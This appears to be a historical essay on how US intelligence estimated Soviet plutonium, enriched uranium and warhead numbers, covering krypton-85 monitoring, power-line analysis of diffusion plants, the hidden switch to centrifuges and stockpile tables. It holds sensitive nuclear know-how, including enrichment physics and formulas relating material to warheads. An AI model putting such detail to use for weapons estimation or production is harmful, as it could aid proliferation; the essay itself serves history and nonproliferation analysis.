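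A civilian plant that reprocesses 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year separates about 10 tonnes of plutonium and releases at least 230,000 terabecquerels of krypton-85, even if the fuel has cooled for five years. A military programme that separates two tonnes of plutonium a year releases around 30,000 terabecquerels. To detect that programme by subtracting the civilian release from the total, analysts would have to know the civilian release to much better than 13 percent. The world now reprocesses about 2,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year, twice as much as this plant.

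Inspectors today mostly want to know whether a small secret plant exists, so they need to detect its plume before it disperses. Kemp and Schlosser (2008), in *A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing*, analysed measurements from Tsukuba, Japan, and recommended a detection limit of at least 0.14 becquerel per cubic metre above the background. To raise the average of the whole atmosphere by that much, a country would have to separate 33 to 40 tonnes of plutonium from low-burnup fuel. Far smaller amounts are detectable close to a plant. Around Karlsruhe, the smallest detectable rate of separation was 2 grams a week at 0.7 kilometres and a kilogram a week at 130 kilometres. Local winds also make a large difference. At 60 kilometres from the Japanese plant at Tokai, the smallest detectable rate was 6.3 kilograms a week, higher than at 130 kilometres from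 Karlsruhe.

Schoeppner proposes searching a whole country by taking air samples at random places. About 50 samples a day would give 90 percent certainty that an area of 10 million square kilometres, about the size of the United States, contains no significant reprocessing. A plant that separates only enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year would go undetected about half the time, and detecting it with 90 percent certainty would take about 150 samples a day. The search would need fewer samples if civilian reprocessing ended, because the krypton-85 background would then halve every 10.8 years.

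## Electricity supply as a measure of uranium enrichment

Enriching uranium releases no krypton-85, but gaseous diffusion uses so much electricity that analysts could try to estimate a plant's output from its power supply. They needed to know how much power the plant received and how much electricity it used per unit of separative work. By 1959 they had a good figure for the power supplied to the main Soviet plant, but not for how efficiently the plant used it.

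### Why diffusion needs so much power

A molecule of uranium hexafluoride has a mass of 349 units if it contains uranium-235 and 352 if it contains uranium-238. At the same temperature the lighter molecules move slightly faster and hit the barrier more often. A single passage therefore multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most

√(352 / 349) ≈ 1.0043.

The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is about 1 to 140 in natural uranium and 9 to 1 in 90 percent enriched uranium, some 1,260 times higher. Each gaseous diffusion stage can multiply this ratio by at most 1.0043, so reaching 90 percent takes at least ln(1,260) / ln(1.0043), or nearly 1,700, stages in a row. Real plants need more because their barriers separate the isotopes less than perfectly. The gas loses pressure at every barrier, so a compressor has to compress it again before the next one. Gas that does not pass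 through a barrier returns to an earlier stage, so the plant pumps the same uranium many times.

The demand for power influenced where governments built these plants. The United States put its first one at Oak Ridge partly because the Tennessee Valley Authority's coal and hydroelectric stations could supply it, according to Science for Democratic Action (2005), a newsletter on nuclear issues. France built its Georges Besse plant beside the Tricastin nuclear power station because the plant needed the output of three or four of the reactors there. Nearly all this electricity becomes heat, which operators have to remove with water. The American plant at Paducah, Kentucky, circulated 500 million gallons of water a day.

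The compressors in a diffusion plant run day and night, so the plant draws nearly the same power at all hours. An outside analyst can therefore estimate its annual electricity use by multiplying that power by the hours in a year, without knowing much about the plant's operating schedule.

### From megawatts to kilograms

The yearly output of a diffusion plant that makes only weapon-grade uranium is

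H = P × 8,760,000 × L / (e × s),

where H is the output in kilograms and P is the power supply in megawatts. One megawatt delivers 8,760,000 kilowatt-hours in a year. L is the share of this electricity that the enrichment equipment actually uses, e is the number of kilowatt-hours for each SWU, and s is the number of SWU for each kilogram of product.

If a plant receives 1,000 megawatts all year and uses all of it for enrichment, it consumes 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 2,500 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (SWU), the plant produces about 3.5 million SWU. At 200 SWU per kilogram of highly enriched uranium (HEU), that yields about 17.5 tonnes of HEU.

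The figure of 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU comes from La Radioactivité's *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity*, which describes the Georges Besse plant of 1979, so it is probably too low for the 1950s. In the early 1970s the American diffusion plants needed about 6,000 megawatts for a capacity of 17.2 million SWU a year, or roughly 3,050 kilowatt-hours per SWU. The table shows what the same 1,000 megawatts would produce at different efficiencies.

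| Kilowatt-hours per SWU | Separative work in a year | HEU in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 3.5 million SWU | 17.5 tonnes |
| 3,050 | 2.9 million SWU | 14 tonnes |
| 4,000 | 2.2 million SWU | 11 tonnes |
| 8,000 | 1.1 million SWU | 5.5 tonnes |

The value of s matters less. It depends mainly on the tails assay, for which Podvig cites reported values of 0.2 to 0.36 percent at Soviet and Russian plants. Producing a kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium takes about 227 SWU at the low end of that range and 180 SWU at the high end, so 3.5 million SWU would produce between 15 and 20 tonnes.

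### How analysts located the plants

When analysts looked for Soviet diffusion plants in the Urals, large electricity supplies first led them to the wrong town.

Intelligence analysts knew that the Soviets had an enrichment plant, because they had exploded uranium-235 in 1951. By the early 1950s the analysts had narrowed the search to two atomic sites in the northern Urals, Nizhnaya Tura and Verkh-Neivinsk. Lowenhaupt recalls that Nizhnaya Tura seemed the more likely, since the Soviets had built a large power station there after the war. Several former prisoners of war knew that German scientists from Sukhumi had visited the plant, but they knew it only as "Kefirstadt", after kefir, the fermented milk popular there. When the scientists came home in 1955, they identified Kefirstadt as Verkh-Neivinsk, which was connected to the power station at Nizhnaya Tura by a transmission line about 100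 miles long.

The suspicion about Nizhnaya Tura was partly right. In Podvig's account, the first diffusion plant at Verkh-Neivinsk could initially enrich uranium only to 75 percent, and an electromagnetic plant at Nizhnaya Tura raised it to 90 percent. Analysts had wondered at the time whether the Soviets were using more than one process, but as late as 1967 Lowenhaupt wrote that the Soviets had never put the electromagnetic method into practice.

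Analysts learned the location of the Tomsk plant from a German tailor. A fur hat that John Craig, a CIA scientific officer, had obtained in summer 1956 carried traces of slightly enriched uranium, which suggested an enrichment plant. The traces could also have come from a factory making warhead parts, but Lowenhaupt thought the site was much too large for that. The traces could not show how much uranium the plant enriched.

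U-2 photographs from August 1957 gave a first indication of the enrichment plant's size. They showed four diffusion buildings in operation and a fifth under construction, together about one-sixth the size of the installation at Oak Ridge, which drew some 2,000 megawatts. If power use scaled with size, the plant drew about 330 megawatts. This is consistent with the capacity of the on-site power station, which the mission report estimated at 400 megawatts, with more power available from the city and the regional grid.

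According to NonPro Archive, the agencies believed in 1961 that the only large diffusion plants running were these two and the probable third near Lake Baikal. They were right, because the fourth, at Krasnoyarsk-45, did not start until October 1962.

### The control room in Sverdlovsk

The best estimate of the power supply to the plant at Verkh-Neivinsk, near Sverdlovsk, came from a magazine photograph, as Lowenhaupt describes in *The Decryption of a Picture*. The CIA had known what the plant was for three years by then, although some retellings credit the photograph with revealing it.

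In August 1958 Charles Reeves, who gathered data for the CIA on power stations and transmission lines near atomic sites, showed Lowenhaupt a picture he had found in the July issue of *Ogonëk*, a Soviet illustrated weekly. It was of the control room of the Urals power system, with a diagram of the grid covering the wall. Reeves had once run the Boston area's grid from a similar room. Soviet censors had taped over the names and meters, and someone had cropped out part of the diagram.

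Reeves belonged to one of two groups at the CIA working on the problem. The agency's economic analysts estimated how much electricity a region generated, subtracted what ordinary industry and households used, and attributed the rest to the atomic sites. In a large region, small errors in these estimates can greatly change the result. In 1961 the CIA used satellite photographs to estimate that the Urals had about 6,500 megawatts of capacity available. If everything except the enrichment plant at Verkh-Neivinsk used 5,000 megawatts, a 5 percent error in that figure would be 250 megawatts, about a quarter of the plant's supply.

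Reeves worked from the power lines instead. The power entering any junction in a grid must equal the power leaving it, so an analyst can calculate how much flows to a particular substation by knowing what the nearby generators produce, how the lines connect them, and roughly what the towns along the way consume. The photograph appeared to show how the lines connected, but Reeves would first have to work out what its symbols meant.

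He first recognised a hydroelectric station on the Kama river near Perm. A meter in the foreground hid its 24 generators, but he knew the pattern of its transmission lines from a Soviet trade journal. The Soviets had also published that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from there to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, which let him identify the next board on the wall, and then several others. He could test his reading on two power stations that a British delegation had visited in 1957. The visitors had counted five generators at one and eight at the other, and the boards he had assigned to these stations showed five and eight dots.

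The dots next to the transmission lines were harder to interpret. If they stood for transformers, Reeves could have read the power flow at a large substation almost directly from its board. He decided that they were switches and calculated the flow from the lines and generators. Later photographs confirmed his interpretation.

The work took five months. Reeves recalled using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners, four from visiting delegations and about 25 local photographs. A second copy of the *Ogonëk* picture, cropped slightly higher, helped him infer a large substation at Verkh-Neivinsk that the first copy had not shown. A Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals mentioned a 102-mile line from Nizhnaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk", in service since August 1951. On a map, Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway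 and reached Verkh-Neivinsk. Pictures from a camera balloon recovered in Iceland later showed that the line bypassed the one large industrial town on the way, so the power station at Nizhnaya Tura existed to supply the atomic sites.

In April 1959 Reeves concluded that ten power lines supplied Verkh-Neivinsk with 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent. He put the plutonium complex at Kyshtym at 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30 percent, and the site at Nizhnaya Tura at up to 100 megawatts. A U-2 photographed Verkh-Neivinsk that July, and analysts who studied its substations found his figure only about 10 percent too high. Their finding was also an outside estimate, but it used different evidence. The actual supply was probably close to 900 megawatts.

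Lowenhaupt wrote that a plant's output of fissile material is directly proportional to the power it consumes. This was of little use for estimating plutonium production at Kyshtym from the 150 megawatts of electricity, since a plutonium reactor needs electricity mainly for its pumps. For a diffusion plant, the statement is true only as long as the efficiency stays the same.

Analysts could not calculate the total stock of enriched uranium from a power figure for one year. They also needed the earlier figures because the plant at Verkh-Neivinsk had grown so fast, and Reeves and the economic analysts took another year to reconstruct the power supply to the Urals sites from 1947 to 1957. Podvig estimates that the plant's capacity rose from about 0.01 million SWU a year when it opened in late 1949 to 0.9 million at the end of 1957. An analyst who assumed steady growth between those dates would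 have greatly overestimated the uranium produced in the early years, because more than two thirds of the final capacity came from a single facility that started up in stages from 1955.

### What the agencies knew in 1954 and 1965

In February 1954 the intelligence agencies knew neither how much power the Soviet enrichment plants received nor how efficiently they used it. The CIA called the lack of evidence on Soviet separation capacity "one of the most serious gaps" in its intelligence on the programme. It nevertheless adopted a middle figure for uranium-235, which was used in a forecast for military planners. In one example from the forecast, the Soviets could have had 12 one-megaton uranium weapons at the end of 1953 and 80 by the middle of 1957. By Podvig's reconstruction, the plant at Verkh-Neivinsk had a capacity of about 0.06 million SWU a year at the time of the estimate, enough for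 some 300 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. The plant at Tomsk had been running for only seven months.

According to Bukharin, the National Intelligence Estimate of May 1965 used overhead imagery and analysis of the grid to give reasonably accurate figures for the power supplied to the Soviet diffusion plants. It described the plants' efficiency, and therefore their production capacity, as very uncertain.

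With power known only to within 15 percent and efficiency somewhere between 2,500 and 4,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU, a plant like the one in the worked example could make between 9 and 20 tonnes of HEU a year. Knowing the power exactly would narrow that range only to between 11 and 17.5 tonnes. After 1959, further work on power lines could do little to improve the estimate of output.

### Why efficiency could not be seen from outside

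The efficiency of a diffusion plant depends mostly on the barriers. Their pores have to be so fine that molecules pass through one at a time. If some are too wide, gas streams through them without separating, and the compressors use the same electricity for less separative work. Higher gas pressure moves more uranium through each stage but makes the separation poorer. Efficiency also depends on leaks, losses in the motors and how engineers connect the stages, and all of this is hidden inside sealed pipes.

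An efficient plant and an inefficient one turn the same amount of electricity into the same amount of heat, so measuring the temperature of the cooling water would have confirmed the power figure but not shown the plant's efficiency. Bukharin concludes that a reliable estimate of efficiency would have required detailed knowledge of Soviet diffusion technology and of how the plants ran, which remote sensors could not provide. The Germans had known one type of barrier well, but they had lost access in 1952.

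The easiest assumption was that Soviet plants were about as efficient as American ones. The comparison was a natural one because Reeves's result, 1,000 megawatts, was about half of what Oak Ridge used. At the later American rate of 3,050 kilowatt-hours per SWU, a supply of 900 megawatts would give Verkh-Neivinsk a capacity of 2.6 million SWU a year. Podvig's reconstruction puts the capacity at 0.9 million at the end of 1957 and, after a programme of upgrades, 1.8 million in 1962. An analyst who knew the plant's power supply almost exactly could therefore have overestimated its capacity by a factor of between one and a half and three. The 1961 figure for cumulative uranium-235 probably depended heavily on such an assumption.

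Podvig's capacities are also estimates and may be too low. Combined with a supply of 900 megawatts, they imply that the plant used between 4,400 and 8,800 kilowatt-hours per SWU, though the town and workshops must have used some of that electricity. One Russian figure for diffusion, 600,000 kilowatt-hours for a kilogram of 90 percent uranium, is only about 3,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU, but it may apply to the improved machines of later years.

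Efficiency could also differ from one Soviet plant to another. According to Podvig, Tomsk had a capacity of about 1.3 million SWU a year in 1961, when all six of its buildings were running. If the four buildings that the U-2 photographed in operation in 1957 provided two thirds of that capacity and drew 330 megawatts, Tomsk needed about 3,300 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Both assumptions are rough, since Lowenhaupt does not say whether "one-sixth the size" refers to power or floor space. But Tomsk was the newer plant and may well have had better equipment, so even a spy's report on the efficiency of one plant would have been an uncertain guide to the other.

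Upgrades could raise enrichment output without analysts noticing, as they could at reactors. Upgrades at Verkh-Neivinsk between 1958 and 1962 doubled the capacity of the existing diffusion plants. To the extent that this increase came from better barriers and compressors, the power lines would have carried no more electricity than before.

The power supply at least gave analysts an upper limit on enrichment. Even at 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, a plant with 900 megawatts could produce at most about 3.2 million SWU a year. But this limit applied only to diffusion. A modern centrifuge plant needs about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, according to La Radioactivité, and could do the same work with 18 megawatts.

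## The undetected switch to gas centrifuges

Soviet engineers started a pilot centrifuge plant at Verkh-Neivinsk in 1957, two years before the CIA worked out how much electricity the site received. By 1993 centrifuges had replaced gaseous diffusion at all four large Soviet enrichment plants. US analysts did not detect the change when it began, even though the CIA had known of Soviet centrifuge research since 1955 and one of the programme's engineers later rebuilt the machine at an American university.

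### How the Soviet machine worked

In a gas centrifuge, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is higher at the centre of the spinning tube than at the wall, by a factor of

α = exp(ΔM × v² / (2 × R × T)),

where ΔM is the difference in mass between the two kinds of molecule (0.003 kilogram per mole), v is the speed of the wall in metres per second, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 metres per second, a realistic speed for a machine of 1960, α is about 1.056 at room temperature. About 130 such steps in a row would take natural uranium to 90 percent, compared with nearly 1,700 for diffusion, and real machines need fewer because they circulate the gas along the tube to multiply the effect.

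Once the tube is up to speed, keeping it spinning in a vacuum takes little power. But each centrifuge handles very little gas. A Soviet machine of the early 1960s did about one SWU a year, so about 200 of them needed a year to make a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium.

American scientists had tried centrifuges first. In 1941, the US government gave centrifuge research nearly four times as much money as diffusion, according to Wellerstein's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012). But Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia could not make centrifuges reliable, and the Manhattan Project dropped them in 1944. Kemp (2009) writes in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* that the United States decided after the war that centrifuges were not a viable alternative.

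One of the main difficulties with gas centrifuges is that a spinning tube bends and vibrates at certain critical speeds and can destroy itself. The Soviet design used a tube short enough to stay below the first of these speeds. The tube stood on the tip of a needle with almost no friction, and loose bearings let it spin around its own centre of mass. None of this required special materials, and engineers had known most of the solutions since about 1900. The Americans had given up on centrifuges because of faults in one design.

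Sources disagree about who deserves credit for the centrifuge. Wellerstein credits the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe and Max Steenbeck, who led the group. Bukharin writes that Russian experts proposed the short machine in early 1952. Oleynikov's *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000) describes Steenbeck as a pioneer of the longer type that spins above its critical speeds.

### From pilot plant to full replacement

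The Soviet government ordered the pilot plant, with 2,435 centrifuges, in October 1955. After dismantling the first diffusion plant at Verkh-Neivinsk, engineers installed the centrifuges in its building. Podvig gives the pilot plant's capacity as 1,500 SWU a year, enough for only about 7 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, so it was useful as a test of whether thousands of machines could run together. When a U-2 photographed the site in July 1959, the pilot plant had been running for about two years, but from the air it looked like an old diffusion building.

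A first industrial facility followed inside another diffusion building, and in August 1960 the government ordered a much larger one. Historians disagree about when it started operating. Bukharin, drawing on a 1999 newsletter from the Verkh-Neivinsk complex, writes that it started up in three phases from 1962 to 1964. Podvig, drawing on a Russian history published in 2009, dates the three phases to between 1964 and 1966. Both are evidently describing the same plant, which reportedly held 700,000 centrifuges. Podvig estimates that it added about 0.72 million SWU a year, or 40 percent, to the site's capacity.

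According to Bukharin, the Soviet Union chose short centrifuges because its factories were good at making large numbers of fairly simple but reliable items. The factories were in ordinary industrial cities such as Vladimir and Kovrov, far from the enrichment plants.

From 1967 centrifuges began to replace diffusion machines as well as add to them. The table follows Podvig except where it names Bukharin.

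| Plant | First industrial centrifuges | End of diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Verkh-Neivinsk | 1964 (1962 in Bukharin's account) | Replacement from 1967, apparently complete by 1979 |
| Krasnoyarsk-45 | June 1964 | Replacement from 1976, last machines stopped in 1990 |
| Tomsk | After 1973 | Replacement from 1973, complete by 1993 |
| Angarsk | 1990 | Complete by 1993 |

Angarsk was the last plant to switch because it lies in an earthquake zone, and Soviet engineers did not have a centrifuge that could withstand tremors until the late 1980s. The Soviet Union therefore ran both technologies at once for more than 20 years, so anyone looking for diffusion plants could still find them. At Krasnoyarsk-45, the two technologies were in neighbouring buildings.

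### The American judgements of 1964 and 1969

The US agencies considered centrifuges in the 1964 National Intelligence Estimate, which Bukharin quotes. They reasoned that the size of the diffusion complex made significant production by centrifuge or any other method "unlikely".

How wrong this was at the time depends on how much of the large centrifuge plant was running by mid-1964, and accounts differ. The Soviet diffusion plants then had a combined capacity of about 5 million SWU a year, by Podvig's figures. If the centrifuge plant was complete, as Bukharin believes, it provided about an eighth of total Soviet enrichment capacity, enough to produce some 3.5 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium a year. If only the first of its three phases was running, its share was closer to a twentieth, and the agencies were nearly right about current production.

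Analysts treated the large Soviet diffusion complex as a sign that the Soviets did not need centrifuges. This reasoning was weaker than their conclusion, because a country with large diffusion plants has the most to save on electricity by switching, and it already has the trained staff, uranium hexafluoride supply and buildings.

The agencies still had not settled the matter five years later. *Soviet Nuclear Program*, an archive's summary of a Top Secret document from September 1969, mentions Soviet experiments with centrifuges only as speculation. By then Soviet engineers had been replacing diffusion machines for two years. Podvig's figures imply that centrifuges provided about 45 percent of total Soviet capacity in 1971.

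### What the Americans knew about the design

The CIA's first detailed account came from a returned prisoner of war named Kaiblinger, probably a machinist, who had worked on the project at Sinop. The agency's June 1955 report included a centrifuge diagram, a mention of Zippe, and a German colleague's view that nobody could really expect the method to work on an industrial scale. Four months later the Soviet government ordered its pilot plant.

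The Soviets released Zippe in 1956. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, he realised at a conference the next year how far ahead the Soviet design was, and he later patented it. The Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington in early 1957 for a full briefing and then recruited him to rebuild the machine at the University of Virginia, where Beams had worked on the wartime version. Zippe's progress reports from 1958 and 1959 seem to have been unclassified.

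The Americans had learned the centrifuge design from Zippe, the person best placed to explain it. But he had left before the pilot plant opened and could not tell them whether the Soviets had built thousands of machines. The CIA had heard a rumour that members of Steenbeck's group had moved to Leningrad to work on mass production, which was a better clue to whether the Soviets had done so than the design was.

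American centrifuge experts were also worried about a different danger, that a country without nuclear weapons could secretly build a small centrifuge plant. Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge diffusion plant, studied this possibility in February 1960. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reports that Union Carbide thought an industrial country such as Sweden could produce enriched uranium in about five years, with a plant that needed only four megawatts of power. The company had seen no sign that anyone had yet connected even two centrifuges and run them successfully. By then the Soviets had been running about 2,400 for more than two years.

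The Atomic Energy Commission knew of a Soviet centrifuge programme, but in April 1960 its staff thought West Germany's was the most extensive and complete in the world. They wanted more American research, partly to keep track of foreign production of fissile material. The Commission then paid for a small project at Union Carbide, where a team of at most 15 people had a group of connected centrifuges working within 15 months.

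Even this success did not persuade the experts that centrifuges suited a large weapons programme. In *Nth Power Evaluation*, Levin, Powers and Von Halle (1964) considered plants making 50 and 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. They thought nobody would choose centrifuges to make much more than 500 kilograms a year, about a seventh of what the first large Soviet plant could make. They judged Zippe's original machine infeasible even for the smaller plant and included it only for comparison. Their review of foreign programmes covered only non-Communist countries, because they were asking which country might become the next nuclear power.

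Their electricity figures help explain why they did not expect centrifuges to replace diffusion. A centrifuge plant making 500 kilograms a year would need 2.9 to 21 megawatts, depending on the model, while a diffusion plant of American efficiency would need about 35. The best centrifuges would save more than 90 percent of the electricity but still required considerable development, and the worst would save only about 40 percent. A General Electric study from around 1960 had likewise predicted that centrifuges could match the government's prices for enriched uranium within five years, which gave the United States little reason to scrap plants it had already paid for.

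The Atomic Energy Commission (1965) wrote to the White House that it had first sent over the Levin study on 16 July 1964. Bukharin gives the same date for the National Intelligence Estimate in which US intelligence judged significant Soviet centrifuge production unlikely, although the CIA's catalogue dates it to 4 June. On either date, the government was considering centrifuges as a way for smaller countries to make nuclear weapons at about the same time as it discounted them for the Soviet Union.

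Secrecy may have kept the two questions apart. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) reports that only 495 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information by late 1966, compared with 20,000 for diffusion. Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because Levin and colleagues had access to intelligence reports. Mirror-imaging fits better here than it does for the first Soviet bomb. The Americans had abandoned centrifuges and built a very large diffusion complex that they had no plans to replace, and in 1964 the agencies attributed the same choice to the Soviets. An older prejudice may also have contributed. Oleynikov notes that Americans in the 1950s often credited Soviet achievements to a few captured Germans, and by 1964 those Germans had long since gone home.

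### Moscow's silence

Nikolai Sinev, the chief Soviet centrifuge designer in the 1950s, later wrote that Soviet nuclear officials had learned of Zippe's Western patents and considered them plagiarism. They decided not to protest, because a protest would have shown that the Soviet Union was working on centrifuges, and they preferred to let the West believe that their country still relied on inefficient diffusion. Sinev wrote that the patent rights were given up to conceal the industrial use of centrifuges, which stayed hidden for over 30 years. Another participant complained bitterly that this secrecy had done enormous economic damage.

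Sinev was hardly neutral about Zippe, and the account appeared in 1991, long after the event. It is still plausible, since a patent claim would have revealed to Western governments how much Moscow valued the design. But Zippe had already described the Soviet research to the Americans, so silence could only help hide the decision to build centrifuges on a large scale.

Exports made the switch to centrifuges harder to hide. The Soviet Union offered to enrich uranium for foreign customers in 1968, signed its first contract with France in 1971 and made the first delivery from Verkh-Neivinsk in 1973. Bukharin says it made the offer because it needed less new weapon-grade uranium while centrifuges kept adding capacity. Workers at a special facility filled standard Western containers with uranium for the customers, who did not need to see how the plant had enriched it. But customers could see that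 the Soviets had spare capacity and sold it cheaply.

It is unclear when US intelligence became convinced that the Soviet Union had switched to centrifuges. By the late 1980s, Soviet prices had prompted much speculation about the technology in the uranium trade, according to *Soviet centrifuge enrichment*, an article in a monthly nuclear industry report. Alexander Chernov of the Soviet export agency Techsnabexport publicly confirmed the use of centrifuges in September 1989, when he told the Uranium Institute that they made up a major part of Soviet capacity and used 20 to 30 times less energy than diffusion. The Soviet Union had stopped making highly enriched uranium the year before.

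### The effect on estimates based on electricity

Chernov's figure means that a centrifuge plant does 20 to 30 times as much separative work as a diffusion plant with the same power supply. An analyst who measured the power supply perfectly but assumed the plant used diffusion would underestimate its capacity by that factor.

The table shows how the error would have grown at Verkh-Neivinsk. It assumes that centrifuges there used 150 kilowatt-hours per SWU and that diffusion used 4,400, which follows from a power supply of 900 megawatts and Podvig's capacity figure for 1962. The last column gives the capacity an analyst would infer from the power supply by applying the American diffusion figure of 3,050 to the whole site.

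| Year | Capacity, based on Podvig (million SWU a year) | Power needed (megawatts) | Capacity inferred from power (million SWU a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1.8 | 900 | 2.6 |
| 1966 | 2.5 | 920 | 2.6 |
| 1971 | 6.2 | 740 | 2.1 |
| 1979 | 9.5 | 160 | 0.5 |

In 1966 the analyst would have been almost exactly right by luck, because overrating the efficiency of the diffusion machines would have made up for missing the centrifuges. The new centrifuge plant needed only about 12 megawatts to produce its 0.72 million SWU, far less than the 150-megawatt margin of error in the CIA's 1959 figure for the site.

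Between 1966 and 1979 the plant's capacity nearly quadrupled while, under these assumptions, its power supply fell by more than 80 percent. An analyst relying on power lines would have concluded that the plant was closing down. The first large drop, of about 250 megawatts, would have come in 1966 and 1967, when the site shut its older diffusion plants. The analyst could easily have mistaken this for a cut in weapons production, because Soviet demand for new weapon-grade uranium was in fact declining. By the late 1970s the fall in power would have been much harder to reconcile with growing exports.

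Photographs of the buildings would not have corrected the error, because Soviet engineers put the centrifuges inside the old diffusion halls, stacked in several layers to fit very large numbers. At Verkh-Neivinsk they filled two such buildings, each with about 60,000 square metres of floor, and raised their combined capacity to more than 2 million SWU a year. With diffusion machines, the larger of the two plants had managed 0.1 million, or perhaps 0.2 million after upgrades. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) argues that the properties of centrifuges make a secret programme enormously difficult to detect. The existence of the Soviet plants was known by then, but their conversion to centrifuges was still secret.

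Podvig estimates that centrifuges did about 70 percent of Soviet enrichment work up to 1988, or some 280 million of 400 million separative work units (SWU). Diffusion plants did the other 120 million. Fuel for power stations, ships and research reactors took about 136 million SWU, including 40 million that the Soviets sold to Western Europe. Because this was more than the diffusion plants produced, an outside analyst who knew their output exactly, but did not know about the centrifuges, would have calculated that the Soviet Union had no enrichment capacity left for weapons.

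## From kilograms of material to numbers of warheads

To convert an estimate of Soviet plutonium and enriched uranium into a number of warheads, analysts had to know how much material each weapon contained. Until 1963 they could work this out partly from the debris of Soviet tests. Later they relied more on counts of missiles, aircraft and storage sites.

### The calculation

For one material, the largest possible number of warheads is

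N = (M − T − W − R) / m,

where M is all the material the country has produced, T is what it has used up in tests, W is what its plants have in process as solutions, scrap and unfinished parts, R is what it holds in reserve or has put to other uses, and m is the average amount in a warhead.

Suppose a country has produced 10 tonnes of plutonium, of which 2 tonnes are unavailable. At 4 kilograms per warhead, the other 8 tonnes are enough for 2,000 warheads. If production was really 11 tonnes, the country could have 250 more. With the original 8 tonnes, it could have 667 more if its designers need only 3 kilograms per warhead, or 400 fewer if they need 5.

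The calculation is harder with two materials. A composite core contains both plutonium and uranium-235, so designers who are short of one can use more of the other, and the same stocks can produce many different arsenals. A country can also reuse material from old warheads in new ones, so N limits the number of warheads that exist at one time, not the total ever built.

### Evidence from test debris

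American aircraft collected dust from Soviet atmospheric tests on filters. Each filter caught a tiny and unknown fraction of the bomb, but analysts could still measure ratios. The fission products showed how many atoms had split, and the leftover plutonium or uranium-235 showed how many had not. The share that split is the weapon's efficiency, ε. Splitting a whole kilogram releases about 17.5 kilotons, so the material in the weapon is

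m = Y / (17.5 × ε),

where Y is the energy from fission in kilotons, which analysts estimated separately, for example from pressure waves in the air.

According to *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production*, the first Soviet test, in 1949, used a copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki and yielded 20 kilotons. That bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, which implies an efficiency of 19 percent. At the same yield, a measured efficiency of 15 percent would imply 7.6 kilograms of plutonium, and 23 percent would imply 5.0. The actual calculation was more complicated because the natural uranium around the core supplied some of the energy and because different elements condense at different temperatures as a fireball cools.

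Debris also showed which materials a weapon contained and whether it used fusion. In February 1954 the CIA concluded that the Soviets were boosting some of their weapons. In a boosted weapon, neutrons from a fusion reaction split more of the fissile material, but the fusion itself adds little energy.

The evidence on yield seems to have been good. JAEIC took 40 kilotons as the typical yield of weapons based on the 1951 Soviet tests. Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of the first Soviet weapons laboratory, later said the bombs developed from those tests were more than twice as powerful as the 1949 design and much lighter.

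### The stockpile table of 1954

JAEIC had no clear evidence of which types of weapon the Soviets would stockpile, or how many of each, so it calculated two example stockpiles from the same estimated amount of material. In one, the Soviets made only unboosted 40-kiloton weapons. In the other, they put their uranium-235 into boosted one-megaton weapons and their plutonium into two smaller types.

| | End of 1953 | Mid-1955 | Mid-1957 |
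|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform stockpile:** 40 kilotons | 180 | 390 | 800 |
| Total yield (megatons) | 7.2 | 15.6 | 32 |
| **Mixed stockpile:** 1,000 kilotons | 12 | 34 | 80 |
| 60 kilotons | 60 | 125 | 235 |
| 5 kilotons | 190 | 375 | 700 |
| All mixed weapons | 262 | 534 | 1,015 |
| Total yield (megatons) | 16.5 | 43.4 | 97.5 |

The mixed stockpile has 46 percent more weapons than the uniform one at the end of 1953. By mid-1957 it has only 27 percent more, but three times the yield.

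The committee also considered the more extreme choices of putting all the material into large weapons or all of it into 5-kiloton ones. The CIA's summary does not include the number of kilograms each type needed. If a 60-kiloton weapon took twice as much plutonium as a 5-kiloton one, the Soviets could have had 167 large weapons at the end of 1953, including 12 one-megaton weapons, or at least 310 small ones. They could have had even more small ones by using the uranium in composite cores.

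Errors in estimated production would have changed the count less. The CIA's range for reactor power, 900 to 1,200 megawatts, extends about 14 percent either side of its midpoint. A 14 percent change in plutonium changes the mixed stockpile of 1953 by 35 weapons, while the choice between the two examples changes it by 82. The uranium estimate was much weaker, but if the Soviets had only half as much uranium as the CIA assumed, the mixed stockpile would have had only six fewer weapons. Its total yield, however, would have fallen from 16.5 to 10.5 megatons, so the weak uranium estimate mattered a great deal to a planner estimating how much destruction the Soviets could cause.

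The design assumptions also went out of date quickly. The one-megaton weapons account for 82 percent of the yield forecast for mid-1957. Their closest Soviet counterpart was the device tested in August 1953, which yielded about 400 kilotons, according to a caption in a Russian weapons museum. Khariton maintained that his laboratory could have built a one-megaton version, but the Soviets dropped the design in favour of a two-stage weapon, first tested in November 1955. In a two-stage weapon, radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate fusion stage, so a megaton of yield requires much less fissile material. By 1957 the Soviets could probably have made more than 80 megaton-class weapons from the uranium in the forecast. JAEIC had warned that new design principles might upset its projections.

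The forecast for 1953, by contrast, was probably too high. Khariton said that the 1949 design never entered service and that the first bomb put into production entered service only in 1953. The laboratory may have stored some weapons before then, but the armed forces are unlikely to have held anywhere near 180 by the end of that year. The CIA's figure was the number of bombs that the material would allow, but a reader could easily have taken it for a count of finished bombs.

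### What analysts lost in 1963

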